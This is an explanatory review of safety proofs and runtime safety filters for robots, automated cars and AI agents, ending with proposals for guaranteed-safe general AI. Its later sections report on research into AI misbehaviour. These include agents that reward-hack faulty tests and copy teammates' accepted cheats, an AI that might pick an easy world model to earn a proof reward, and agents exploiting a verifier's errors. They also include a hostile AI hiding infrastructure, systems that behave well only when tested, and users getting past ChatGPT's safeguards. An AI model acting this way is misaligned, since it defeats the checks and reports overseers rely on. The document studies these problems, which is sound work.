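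The analysis also revealed faults in the human model. On a 20 by 20 grid, most simulated people took more than 30 steps to reach the other side, because the model rewarded them for touching waypoints but not for making progress. They wandered in wavy lines and often left the grid. A 99% guarantee for a robot strategy against these simulated people is therefore little evidence of how it would perform around real ones, but it is useful to find such faults before building a robot.

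### Contracts learned from driving data

Cheng argues that treating people's actions as random makes robots far too cautious. If drivers sometimes turn aggressively across oncoming traffic, a car that guards against every action with a noticeable probability must always give way. Cheng therefore uses data to define duties.

For each situation, the data give a set of "expected" actions, the smallest set that covers more than half of what drivers do. A larger set of "reasonable" actions covers a share of more than 1 − ε, which was 90% in the simulations. What a driver may do depends on the intention the driver has signalled:

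| Signalled intention | Permitted actions |
|---|---|
| Distracted | Expected actions |
| Yielding | Reasonable actions that make way |
| Aggressive | Reasonable actions |
| Adversarial | Anything physically possible |

Drivers may go beyond these limits, but only with an action that signals their new intention and can't cause a collision, whatever reasonable action the other driver takes. For example, a driver may suddenly change lanes if the gap is large enough to be safe whatever the car behind reasonably does. The automated car keeps track of every intention that fits what it has seen and looks for a plan that avoids a collision with any action those intentions permit. If it finds no such plan, it brakes.

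Cheng's theorem states that, with probability 1 − δ, the car collides with another agent only if that agent breaks its contract. The δ covers errors in learning the sets from limited data, not the chance that people break their contracts. The theorem also assumes that braking is always safe, which was false in the earlier example, where a lorry hit the car from behind.

The calculation of δ seems to be wrong too. To allow for limited data, the method draws several probability distributions that fit the data and combines the resulting sets. The formula gives 10 draws for the expected actions at 99.9% confidence, however little data there is. But with 100 possible actions and no data, each draw gives a set of about 19 actions, and ten such sets together contain all the truly expected actions less than a tenth of the time.

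In 100 simulated trials with two to nine cars on a motorway, no cars collided, and they reached their target lanes more than 90% of the time. This shows that the contracts leave cars enough freedom to drive, but it isn't strong evidence of safety, because every car ran the same planner and was designed to comply. The simulation also used a single draw, so it didn't test the calculation of δ. Cheng acknowledges that the main question is whether people respect such contracts, and that tests with human drivers are still needed.

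### Two machines with incompatible contracts

Even machines that always meet their guarantees can collide if one machine's guarantees don't satisfy another's assumptions. Suppose one manufacturer's cars follow at the 53 m from the table, assuming that nobody brakes harder than 8 m/s², while another's guarantee only that they brake no harder than 10 m/s². The first manufacturer can prove that its cars never collide with one another if they all brake at no more than 8 m/s², and the second can prove the same for its cars if they keep a larger distance. But if a car from the second fleet brakes at its limit in front of one from the first, the rear car can hit it at up to 11.6 m/s while doing everything its contract requires.

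Two contracts are compatible if each agent's guarantee implies what the other assumes. "At most 10 m/s²" doesn't imply "at most 8 m/s²", so these contracts are incompatible. Engineers can check compatibility before the cars meet, but only if manufacturers publish their contracts. A shared standard for the assumptions, such as IEEE 2846, makes the check easier.

Agreeing on the lower limit would protect the car behind but put anyone in front at greater risk. From 10 m/s, a car needs 5 m to stop at 10 m/s² and 6.25 m at 8 m/s². If a child is 5.5 m away when braking begins, the car would stop in time only at the higher rate. RSS keeps its limit on braking even in an emergency manoeuvre, so a regulator who chooses B also decides how to divide the risk between the child and the people in the following car.

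Other conflicts involve no numbers. If one company's drones always dodge to their right and another's always dodge to their left, a drone from each company meeting head-on will move to the same side. Both fleets may have flown for years without a collision among their own drones. If both companies instead program their drones to wait until the oncoming drone has passed, the two won't collide, but both will keep waiting.

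### Agents that exploit caution

An automated car that leaves an 83 m gap in front of it on a busy motorway encourages other drivers to cut in. If a 5 m car moves into the middle of the gap, the automated car has 39 m left. The other driver has broken the rules, but the automated car must still restore a safe distance if it can. If it brakes at 4 m/s², it has to slow from 30 to about 25 m/s before the gap is safe at the new speeds. Drivers who learn this can cut in repeatedly, and each time the automated car and the traffic behind it have to brake.

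This causes delay but doesn't invalidate the proof as long as every intruder leaves enough room. Deception is more dangerous. Under Cheng's contracts, a driver who brakes signals an intention to yield, and the automated car may then move in front. A driver who brakes, waits for the car to move in front and then accelerates has broken the contract and is correctly blamed under the theorem, but the theorem doesn't prevent the crash.

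The crossing rule is even easier to exploit. The car stays stopped until nobody is within 5 m of the lane, so one person standing 4 m away can hold it there indefinitely. Giving the car priority at a green light would solve this, because the car could then assume that the person will stay put. But the car may be unable to tell that person from the child who knows no rules, so it could also drive past the child at normal speed.

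## Checking the model while the system runs

People break the rules that a proof assumes, and roads turn out more slippery than the model predicts. Many engineers therefore add a safety filter, which checks each proposed action while the machine runs and replaces it when safety can no longer be shown. The main controller, which might be a neural network, then doesn't need to be verified, because the proof covers only the filter and a simpler backup controller.

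### The loop and its proof

At each time step, the filter predicts where the proposed action would lead and tests whether the backup controller could keep the machine safe from there. If it could, the filter passes the action; otherwise, the backup controller takes over.

Suppose someone is standing on the crossing 12 m ahead of a car travelling at 10 m/s. The filter runs ten times a second, and its backup is to brake at 5 m/s², which for now we assume takes effect immediately. A neural network proposes to accelerate at 2 m/s². After a tenth of a second, the car would have covered 1 m and reached 10.2 m/s, from which it needs 10.4 m to stop. The total of 11.4 m is less than 12 m, so the filter allows the action. The network then proposes the same acceleration again. The person is now 11 m away, and accelerating for another tenth of a second before braking would take 11.8 m, so the filter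 brakes instead. The car stops about 60 cm short of the person.

Call a state recoverable if the backup controller keeps the machine safe from there forever. A machine that starts in a recoverable state then always stays in one:

- If the filter passes an action, the test has shown that the next state is recoverable.
- If the backup controller acts, the next state lies on the backup's own path, and the rest of that path is safe.

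This induction holds only if the backup works, the test never wrongly passes an action, and the switch takes effect in time. If the road is wet and the brakes deliver only 2.5 m/s², the car in the example hits the person at 7 m/s. If the brakes work but respond half a second late, it hits the person at 6.7 m/s. A test that accounted for the delay and the weaker brakes would have made the car brake much earlier.

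### Noise in the backup run

When the dynamics are noisy, one simulated run of the backup controller proves little, because the real run may differ. *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (Li and Bastani, 2019) simulates many runs. Its backup controller plans a path to a state of rest and steers back towards the path when noise pushes the machine off it. For each time step, the filter fits a box around the deviations from the path in the simulated runs. It allows an action only if these boxes, placed along the planned path, stay in the safe set and the last box lies in a region where another controller can hold the machine.

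With confidence 1 − δ, a box contains the state of a new run with probability at least 1 − ε if the number of simulated runs N satisfies

N ≥ (n·ln(2eN/n) + ln(4/δ))/ε²,

where n is the number of state variables. For a backup run of T steps, the errors add up to (T + 1)·ε and (T + 1)·δ.

Li and Bastani used 1,500 runs in tests with four state variables. For δ = 1%, the formula gives an ε of about 16% per box. However, it seems to use n as the VC dimension of boxes, and the standard value is 2n. The corrected ε is 20%, so five boxes are enough to make the guarantee vacuous. The scenario formula gives a much smaller ε of 1.7% for the same runs, because the smallest box around the samples has only eight adjustable numbers, two for each variable.

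The theorem covers only one step at a time. From a recoverable state, the next state is very likely to be recoverable too, but every further step brings another chance of a large disturbance. Simulating so many runs at every step was too slow, so Li and Bastani computed the boxes once, from a single starting state, and reused them everywhere. They also estimated the final holding region from samples without proving that the machine stays in it. They say these shortcuts break the theoretical guarantees.

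The faster version still performed well in simulation. The tasks were balancing a pole on a moving cart and steering two kinds of particle around obstacles, with 150 runs for each. The learned controller often failed on its own, and a filter that ignored the noise helped only slightly. No runs failed with the robust filter, but the machine reached its goal about 20% less often on the hardest task. By the rule of three, 150 runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 2%. The Wasserstein filter described earlier uses a similar loop and also allows for errors in the noise distribution.

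### A budget for risk

To cover a whole run instead of one step, *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) divides the total failure bound ε into shares ε_t, one for each step, that add up to at most ε. It trains one policy to do the task and a backup policy that only minimises the probability of ever failing. At step t, the filter allows an action only if the backup would fail with probability below ε_t when it takes over immediately afterwards.

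The proof works by assigning each failure to the last action that the filter passed before it. Only the backup acted after that action, so the failures assigned to step t have a total probability of at most ε_t, and all failures together have a probability of at most ε.

This seems to leave out failures that happen before the filter has passed any action. Suppose ε is 1%, spread evenly over 100 steps. The filter rejects the first action, and the backup has a 0.9% chance of failing immediately. If it survives, the filter passes 99 actions with a risk of 0.009% each. Every check succeeds, but the total risk is about 1.8%. The theorem allows a risk of up to ε for the backup at the start and another ε for the later steps, so the true bound is up to twice as large. Counting the backup's initial risk toward ε would fix this.

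For an infinite horizon the shares have to shrink. One choice that Goodall and Belardinelli suggest is

ε_t = 6ε/(π²·(t + 1)²).

With ε = 1%, the first action may carry a risk of up to 0.6%, and the hundredth only 0.00006%. The filter therefore becomes stricter over time, even if the machine's surroundings stay the same.

The filter also has to reserve part of the budget for model error. As before, an error of η per step adds up to about ηH, where H is now the number of steps within which every danger is assumed to show itself. With a share of 0.01% per step and H = 10, η must be below 0.00001. By the paper's formula, the number of visits to each combination of state and action needed to learn a model this accurate is on the order of ten billion multiplied by the number of states.

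In the main tests, RECREG reached the required level of safety in almost all simulated tasks. It fell short mainly in those with many states, where estimation and exploration are harder. In a separate comparison, RECREG was given the exact transition probabilities instead of having to estimate them. The table shows how often runs were safe in four small simulated tasks for RECREG and ProbShield, an earlier filter that also knows the probabilities.

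| Task | Required | RECREG | ProbShield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 96% | 95.1% | 99.0% |
| Bridge crossing | 95% | 100% | 97.8% |
| Colour bomb | 99% | 99.7% | 98.5% |
| Mini Pac-Man | 99% | 99.7% | 99.3% |

Each filter missed its target once, by no more than the stated margin of error. RECREG scored better on the task itself in all four cases. Goodall and Belardinelli also combined the method with a neural network model for the video game Seaquest, where one rule required the submarine to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. Violations were rare, but nobody has shown that the network is accurate enough for the theorem to apply.

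### People who also try to avoid a collision

A filter for a robot among people has to test its backup against what the people might do. If they might do anything, the robot can hardly move. Inala, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Human-Interactive Control via Shielding*, assume instead that people help to prevent a collision, in the following sense:

- People never risk a collision if they have a course of action that rules it out.
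- They always allow for the possibility that the robot will carry out its backup action, such as braking in a straight line.
- If they can't rule out a collision, they take some action from a known set.

In the tests, this set contained every combination of steering up to 18 degrees to either side and braking at 50 to 100 percent of the robot's own braking rate. The filter allows an action if the robot can then brake without a collision before both it and the person have stopped, whatever the person does within the set. People may also act outside the set, as long as they can still avoid a collision afterwards.

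Suppose a robot car wants to cross a junction ahead of a driver who is 15 m away and travelling at 10 m/s. If the weakest braking in the set is 4 m/s², the driver can stop within 12.5 m, so the robot may go. If it is 2.5 m/s², the driver may need 20 m, and the robot has to wait. The calculation assumes that the driver starts braking in the next step. A driver who looks up a second later and brakes at 4 m/s² needs 22.5 m and hits the robot.

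Inala and colleagues simulated a robot merging, crossing a junction and turning left across traffic. They put the filter around a controller that ignored people, and compared it with a planner that tried to avoid people, assuming they would keep their current speed and direction. In 100 simulations per result, the filtered robot never collided and reached its goal much sooner than the planner. However, they had tuned the filter to be as aggressive as possible without colliding with these same simulated people.

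The results were worse with 18 real people, who steered the other car from a keyboard. Inala and colleagues asked them to put safety first but to try to get there before the robot. The filtered robot was again faster than the planner, but this time it was somewhat less safe. The theorem rules out collisions with anyone who meets its assumptions, so if the program implemented the theorem correctly, some of these people did not meet the assumptions. Inala and colleagues suggest more cautious settings, fitted to data from real drivers.

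### When observations contradict the model

A machine can also compare its observations with what its model allows. In *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, Fulton and Platzer start with several models, each with its own computer-checked safety proof. They derive two tests from each proof, one for whether an action is safe in that model and one for whether an observation fits it. The machine discards every model that an observation contradicts and takes only actions that are safe in all the remaining models.

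If one of the original models is accurate, the machine stays safe. No observation contradicts the accurate model, so it is never ruled out, and every permitted action is safe in it.

Suppose a person is walking along the pavement at 1.5 m/s towards a crossing 3 m wide. In the first model, the person continues along the pavement. In the second, the person turns into the crossing somewhere along its width, at no more than 2 m/s. While both models fit the person's observed movement, the car has to brake as the second one requires. If the person steps onto the crossing, the car discards the first model and waits. If the person instead reaches the near edge and walks past the far edge two seconds later, the car discards the second model and drives on.

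But now the person turns round and runs into the road. This contradicts the first model too, so no models are left. The rule permits any action that is safe in all remaining models, and with none remaining, every action meets that condition. Taken literally, the published algorithm would let the car accelerate. The theorem is still correct, but it offers no protection here because it assumes that one of the models is accurate.

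A programmer can easily add a rule to brake when no model is left, but no proof covers that braking because no remaining model limits what the person does next. The programmer could add a third model in which people may do anything physically possible. The car would never discard this model and would always have to guard against everything it allows, so discarding the others would gain nothing. A compromise is to switch to this broad model only after a contradiction, which protects the person if the car can still stop in time. Inferring confidence in a human model, as described earlier, widens the forecast gradually and so may give an earlier warning.

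Fulton and Platzer tested a simulated cruise control that wasn't given the factor by which the car's acceleration would differ from the command. It used several candidate models, each with a different factor, and had no crashes in 1,000 training episodes, while an earlier method that relied on a single model had 204. One of the candidates had the true factor, so the test doesn't show what happens when every model is wrong.

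Sensor noise makes it harder to tell when a model is wrong. Suppose a car measures a person's position with a typical error of 10 cm and calculates speed from two measurements. It raises an alarm when the result exceeds 2 m/s, the limit in the crossing proof. For someone walking steadily at 1.5 m/s, the false alarm rate depends on the time between the measurements:

| Time between measurements | Typical error in speed | False alarms | Distance covered by a car at 10 m/s |
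|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 1.4 m/s | 36% | 1 m |
| 0.5 s | 0.28 m/s | 4% | 5 m |
| 1 s | 0.14 m/s | 0.02% | 10 m |

A faster alarm is less reliable. If the car waits a full second for a reliable alarm, it has to add that second to its reaction time, and a person running at 3 m/s covers another 3 m.

### A filter around a human driver

Some filters correct a person's actions instead of a program's. *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025) tested two of them on 83 people in a realistic racing simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. Both filters used the same neural network, which estimated the smallest future safety margin if the car were driven as well as possible to stay on the track and away from other cars. The last-resort filter left the driver alone until this margin reached zero and then took over completely. The smooth filter made the smallest change to the driver's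 input that kept at least 70% of the margin in each step. This requirement is the barrier condition from the start of the proofs on noise, with α = 0.7.

Twenty-nine drivers had the smooth filter, 29 had the last-resort filter, and 25 had none. Everyone drove for five minutes without help, ten minutes with their group's filter, if any, and five more minutes without help. They knew only that they might get assistance in the middle session.

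With the smooth filter, drivers had almost no failures, and they left the track significantly less often than drivers without help. Neither the drop in collisions nor the difference in safety between the two filters was statistically significant.

The filters differed more in how they felt to drive with. The smooth filter intervened during 30% of the driving time, compared with 20% for the last-resort filter, but its average correction was smaller (0.18 against 0.31, on controls that run from −1 to 1). Its drivers reported a significantly stronger sense of control than those with the last-resort filter, and the highest satisfaction of the three groups. Drivers without a filter felt most in control, though the difference from the smooth group was not significant. With fewer than 30 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest loss of control.

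Drivers may also have come to rely on the filters. In the last session, both groups that had lost their filter became slower, while the group without one kept improving. These differences were not significant either.

Oh and colleagues don't prove that their filter is safe. The margin comes from three weeks of training in the simulator. Using it to search all possible corrections gave unsatisfactory results, so they considered only corrections on the line between the driver's input and the action of a separately trained backup policy. They also didn't train against hostile opponents, because any car alongside could then cause a collision, making overtaking impossible.

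How a filter feels also affects safety, because drivers can often switch it off. Oh and colleagues mention lane-keeping systems that bounce a car between the lane markings. These systems reduce lane departures, but some drivers lose confidence in them and disable them. If a filter prevents 90% of crashes but 30% of drivers turn it off, it prevents only 63% of crashes overall, assuming both groups drive equally well. Frequent false alarms would probably also lead some drivers to turn a filter off.

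### Testing the fallback

Stopping is a good backup at a crossing, but on a motorway it may cause a crash. Suppose a car travelling at 30 m/s brakes at 8 m/s² and stops after 56 m. A driver 43 m behind, about the usual gap, reacts after a second and brakes at 6 m/s², and so needs 105 m to stop but has only 99 m. If the car brakes at 5 m/s² instead, the driver behind has plenty of room, but the car itself needs 90 m to stop. The filter then has to intervene 34 m earlier for anything in front.

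Inala and colleagues tried two other backups in simulation. On a motorway, the robot pulled over to the rightmost lane before stopping, and it never collided. At a junction, where stopping may block traffic, the robot drove on and braked only after leaving it. The robot never stopped inside the junction and was always safe, but it took slightly longer to reach its goal. These backups require the test to check more. Before a robot enters a junction where it can't stop, the test must establish that the whole way across will stay clear, and if a car relies on the hard shoulder, the test must establish that nobody has parked there.

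The backup may also share the main controller's faults. If both use the same camera and it misses a child, the filter approves the controller's action because its test doesn't include the child. A separate sensor for the filter reduces this risk to the extent that the two sensors fail independently.

Ordinary driving provides little evidence about whether a backup works if the car seldom needs it. An engineer needs about 300 activations without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the backup fails less than 1% of the time. A car that uses its backup once a month would take 25 years to reach 300. Engineers therefore have to trigger the backup deliberately, on wet roads, with heavy loads and with traffic close behind.

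## Proposals to prove general-purpose AI systems safe

Some researchers want to extend safety proofs to general-purpose AI systems, even though no single action is a safe fallback for all the tasks these systems perform. A self-driving car can usually brake when the situation is unclear, but a general-purpose system may write software, advise a patient and bargain with another company's AI within an hour. The dispute over the researchers' plan is mostly about whether anyone can build a good enough model of the world.

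### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose designs with three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world.
- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that holds for the system in the world model.

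The crossing proof has the same components on a small scale. The AI system can remain a black box because the verifier may check each output before it takes effect, as a safety filter does.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone can't give enough assurance for powerful systems. ChatGPT went through months of evaluation, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. A system might also recognise when it is being tested and behave well only then. For comparison, they note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that the rate fell below 0.4% per decade after engineers developed a deeper theory. This shows the value of a good theory, but steel is much easier to model than the people an AI system talks to.

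The specification can be as hard to write as the model. Whether advice is harmful depends on who follows it and on their circumstances, so a rule against harmful advice can't be made precise without a detailed world model.

### People and other AI systems in the world model

The world model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where possible, include too many possibilities rather than too few. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and understandable, because such a model would itself be a general AI. They suggest modelling each person as a set of possible behaviours instead, and requiring the verifier to check them all. The crossing proof does this by allowing any pedestrian movement below 2 m/s.

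Suppose an AI agent handles payments for a company with 20 employees, each of whom may approve, refuse or ignore a request. A verifier may not have to list all of the about 3.5 billion combinations of responses, because it only needs the worst one. In that one, all 20 employees conspire to empty the account. Unless the verifier's model of the employees excludes this, the only agent that passes may be one that never pays anybody. Someone therefore has to decide how many employees might conspire, and the guarantee depends on that number. The same applies if the 20 are AI agents, though nobody has long experience of how often AI agents conspire.

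Dalrymple and colleagues want the model to represent two types of uncertainty. For Bayesian uncertainty, the model assigns probabilities to the possibilities, for example from records of how often employees approve a bad invoice, and the verifier can average over them. For Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, the model lists possibilities without assigning probabilities, which suits a new AI agent that nobody has observed. The verifier must then take the worst case over those possibilities.

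Dalrymple and colleagues also note that model error accumulates with every step, as it does for a car. An agent that acts once a second for a year takes 31.5 million steps, so a 99% safety guarantee for the year requires a model whose probability of error is at most about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per step.

### Judging an action by the most pessimistic plausible theory

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, work out the mathematics of a verifier that doesn't know which world model is right. It keeps a list of candidate theories, each of which assigns probabilities to observations and to harm, and proceeds as follows:

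1. Give each theory a starting probability, called its prior.
2. Update the probabilities with Bayes' rule after every observation.
3. Rank the theories by probability. A theory counts as plausible if it has at least a share α of the combined probability of itself and all theories ranked above it.
4. For each proposed action, find the highest probability of harm that any plausible theory gives, and reject the action if this exceeds a threshold.

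Suppose a car has to decide whether to pass someone at the kerb without slowing down. Harm means the person steps out, and the threshold is 1%. The car has three theories about people at this crossing and sets α to 0.004. It watches people as other cars pass, and nobody steps out.

| | Chance of stepping out | Prior | After 10 people | After 30 people | After 252 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
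| Careful | 0.1% | 60% | 69.9% | 78.0% | 99.6% |
| Impatient | 2% | 30% | 28.8% | 21.9% | 0.39% |
| Reckless | 20% | 10% | 1.3% | 0.02% | about 0 |
| Average over the theories | | 2.7% | 0.9% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Most pessimistic plausible theory | | 20% | 20% | 2% | 0.1% |

A car that used the average would drive on after seeing ten people, but one following the cautious rule would slow down until it had seen 252, when the "impatient" theory stops being plausible.

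The theorem is that if α is less than δ times the prior of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory stays plausible forever, so the true probability of harm never exceeds the bound. In the example, every prior is at least 10%, so α = 0.004 is small enough for 95% confidence whichever theory is true.

The proof uses Ville's inequality again. Let W be 1 divided by the current probability of the true theory. If that theory generates the data, W doesn't rise on average, so the probability that it ever reaches 1/δ times its starting value is at most δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, then, the true theory's probability stays above δ times its prior, which is more than α, and the theory passes the test in step 3. The observations don't have to be independent, as long as the true theory describes how they depend on one another.

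### When the true theory is not on the list

The theorem assumes that the true theory is among the candidates. Suppose people at this crossing almost never step out first, but usually follow anyone who does. The car has watched 252 people who were each alone, so it is 99.6% sure that people are careful. Then a school class arrives, one child runs across, and the rest follow. None of the three theories allows for people following each other, so the bound of 0.1% does not apply to the class.

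Adding theories makes such an omission less likely but lowers the priors. With a million equally likely theories, α must be below 5 × 10⁻⁸ for 95% confidence, so the verifier must consider very unlikely theories. More data eliminates theories that predict the observations badly, but not a theory that fits everything seen so far and predicts disaster only for an action nobody has tried. Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution as an open problem and suggest that a human mentor could demonstrate harmless actions.

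In their experiment, a simulated agent repeatedly chose among ten options with unknown rewards, and any reward above a limit caused an explosion. When α was close to 1, the verifier rejected few actions and explosions were frequent, but when α was close to 0, it rejected almost everything and the agent earned little. With 1,024 equally likely candidate theories, 95% confidence requires α below about 0.00005, which makes the verifier overcautious. The threshold also applies to each action separately, so even a verifier that knew the true theory would allow a 93% chance of an explosion over 25 actions if each carried a 10% risk.

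Exact Bayesian updating is impractical for realistic lists of theories, so Bengio and colleagues expect a neural network to approximate it. They point out that an agent might then learn to propose actions whose risk the network underestimates. The theorem doesn't cover such errors.

### The critics' premises

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that proofs won't give strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term. Dickson starts by distinguishing proofs about symbols from claims about the physical world. Engineers verified software for the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars in 2021, but nobody proved that the lander would land safely. By one analysis, software faults account for about a fifth of the risk of a Mars mission, so perfect software would leave the other four fifths. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every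 safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This seems right, but it makes the guarantee conditional on those assumptions. Dickson accepts formal models as a source of rough estimates but objects to calling the results guarantees.

The next premise is that the worst threats are too complex to model. Predicting whether a new virus is harmful would require simulating years of activity in a human body, whereas a leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated* estimates that biology would need about a thousand years of progress to fill the gap. Steve Omohundro, a co-author of Dalrymple's who replied to Dickson in the comments, stresses that engineers can design systems so that their safety is provable. Proponents can also reply by proving a narrower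 property that needs no model of the body, such as that a DNA synthesiser refuses every sequence on a list of known pathogens, but this doesn't protect anyone from a pathogen that isn't on the list.

Dickson also argues that nobody can measure the present state of the world in enough detail. Mapping a millionth of a human brain took years and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. This premise seems weaker, because a guarantee may not need such detail. The crossing proof, for example, uses a pedestrian's position and top speed but not the state of their brain. However, nobody has found a similarly simple limit on what people might do after reading a chatbot's answer.

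Even a correct proof may describe a different system from the one in use. Someone who talks to a chatbot over the internet can't check that the company is running the system the proof describes. Dickson concludes that proofs would have to come with continuous inspections, which AI companies are unlikely to accept.

Another commenter pointed out that a program that sends only ordinary requests might still trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database server, and no proof checker contains a model of every server. Omohundro avoids this difficulty by aiming to protect the server. Its owner would prove that no attacker of a specified type can, for example, extract its cryptographic keys, and nobody would have to predict what the AI does. A critic replied that a hostile AI could build its own infrastructure in a hidden place, and Omohundro agreed that this problem is potentially huge.

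Dickson's last premise is that AI will get better at proving theorems but will not solve the modelling problems before it is superintelligent, which would be too late to help. Omohundro cited experts who expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026.

### What cheap proofs change

That forecast was right and, if anything, too modest. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem that had been open since the late 1970s. Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026) reports that both proofs have versions for Lean, a program that checks every step. Lance Fortnow, in *VP ≠ VNP* (November 2026), calls the theorem the most important result of the year in its field so far. The same week, OpenAI released a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which concerns paths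 along the edges of high-dimensional solids. The disproof also passed Lean's checks, and Gil Kalai discusses it in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False...* (November 2026).

The most immediate benefit for safety proofs may be fewer mistakes. Lean would have rejected the faulty induction behind Clark's theorem about noisy systems, which stood for three years. When proofs take little effort, engineers can prove a system safe again after every update, or repeat a proof for a thousand candidate models to find the weakest sufficient assumptions. An AI that is good at finding counterexamples can also look for failures that the engineers' model permits.

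Checking a proof does not make a false assumption true. If an engineer thinks there is a 1% chance of an error in a proof and a 5% chance that one of its assumptions is false, the chance that something is wrong is at most 6%, and perfect proof checking lowers that limit only to 5%. A single fast runner could violate the assumptions of the crossing proof, whereas no observation of the world could refute the theorem about VP and VNP, whose definitions mathematicians agree on.

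Proofs that are easy to produce may also create a new danger. If a developer rewards an AI for producing a safety proof, the AI can earn the reward by choosing a model in which the proof is easy, such as one where nobody runs. People therefore have to read the assumptions and the specification even if they never read the proof. This is easy for a toy problem like adding numbers, because everyone knows what addition should do. *Provably Safe AI*, a talk by a proponent, describes how researchers trained a neural network to add numbers, extracted its algorithm as a Python program and proved that the program adds any numbers correctly.

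### The Safeguarded AI programme in 2026

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is putting £59 million into this field, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. When the programme began in 2024 under Dalrymple, its goals were to show AI working in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees and to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper".

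Both aims have since changed. In November 2025 the programme cancelled plans to fund a team that would develop specialised AI for the task. ARIA (2025) explained that ordinary AI progress would probably supply many of the necessary abilities. It moved the £18 million to tools for writing and checking models, specifications and proofs. ARIA also dropped a second funding round for applications in physical systems and made cybersecurity its priority. It is now funding eight cybersecurity projects for £22 million, with targets that include the containment of AI agents and code on Android devices. Dalrymple has become an adviser, and the programme is due to end in late 2027.

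The new director, Nora Ammann, set out the revised plan in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, she considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. The move to cybersecurity makes sense given Dickson's objections, because engineers can model software more exactly than any other part of the world. Ammann also expects that as proofs become easier to produce, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", and the plan includes tools to help people examine these. The plan leaves open how to show that a proof describes the system actually in use.

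Work on less predictable environments continues on a smaller scale. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists active research on certifying AI agents in the world and on supermartingale certificates, while a project on the learning theory of AI safety has closed.

### Markov models of language-model agents

Some researchers model AI agents by fitting a Markov chain to observations of them. In a Markov chain, which is a Markov decision process with no choice of actions, the next state depends only on the present one.

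*ProbGuard* (Wang et al., 2025) describes each moment by a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether a household agent is in the kitchen. It builds a Markov chain by counting how often each combination of facts follows another. In the paper's example, an agent in the kitchen with the stove off turned the stove on in 31 of 184 cases, so the chain gives this step a probability of 16.8%. While the agent runs, a monitor uses the chain to calculate the probability that the agent will stay safe, and intervenes if that probability falls too low.

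In driving tests, the monitor warned up to 15.8 seconds before a violation at a setting that raised no false alarms. With household agents, prompting the agent to think again reduced unsafe behaviour by 65% while keeping 80% of the completed tasks. Stopping the agent reduced unsafe behaviour by 94%, but the agent completed fewer tasks. These improvements are substantial, but the failure rates are still far from what a safety proof for a car would need.

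A Markov chain ignores how an agent reached its present state, but that history may matter a lot if the agent is a language model that can read all of it. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) introduces a test of whether the last two states predict the next one better than the last state alone, and also compares the chain's predictions with runs that weren't used to build it. An accurate chain can be used to calculate an agent's chance of success. For example, if at each step an agent finishes the task with probability 25%, fails with probability 5% and otherwise carries on, it succeeds within three steps with probability 0.25 × (1 + 0.7 + 0.49), or 55%, and eventually with probability 0.25/0.3, or 83%.

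On seven controlled test systems, the predicted success rates were within 5.3 percentage points of the rates in unseen runs. That is accurate enough to decide how many steps to allow an agent, but not to show that the agent fails less than once in 10,000 runs. The method has not yet been tested on raw records from the standard benchmarks for coding and customer-service agents.

Safety calculations can be exact if the environment is already known. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a tool that treats a language model as a policy in a known Markov decision process. A probabilistic model checker determines whether the model and process together meet a safety requirement. The tool requires the language model to choose each action based only on the current state. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) covers several related methods,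 all of which require someone to decide which facts belong in the state.

### Agents that copy one another's cheating

Other agents' behaviour may be one of those facts. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems with one faulty test that only code that broke the rules could pass. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed, or report the fault. Of agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

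Suppose four agents work one after another, and harm follows only if all four cheat. A model fitted to single agents gives each a 0.07 probability of cheating. If the model treats the agents as independent, it gives harm a probability of 0.07⁴, or about 1 in 42,000. But if each later agent sees the previous cheat accepted, and then cheats with probability 0.94, the probability of harm is 0.07 × 0.94³, or 5.8%, which is more than 2,000 times higher. As with pedestrians who react to a robot, probabilities estimated from data in one situation were wrong in another.

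Adding "has seen an accepted cheat" to the state would correct this error, but small changes in wording also affected the agents' behavior. In tests with an empty record, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated after reading one sentence saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Among agents in teams that did not get this sentence, 4 of 68 cheated. A note that an audit had reversed the acceptance of a cheat lowered copying from 96% to 68%. An engineer probably could not list every such sentence in advance.

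Blocking the cheats did not prevent further cheating either. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents still cheated after seeing one in the record. A safety filter that stops a bad action can therefore leave a message that makes the next one more likely. Warnings from honest agents worked better. One cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat when nobody objected, 12 after one warning, and 2 after two.

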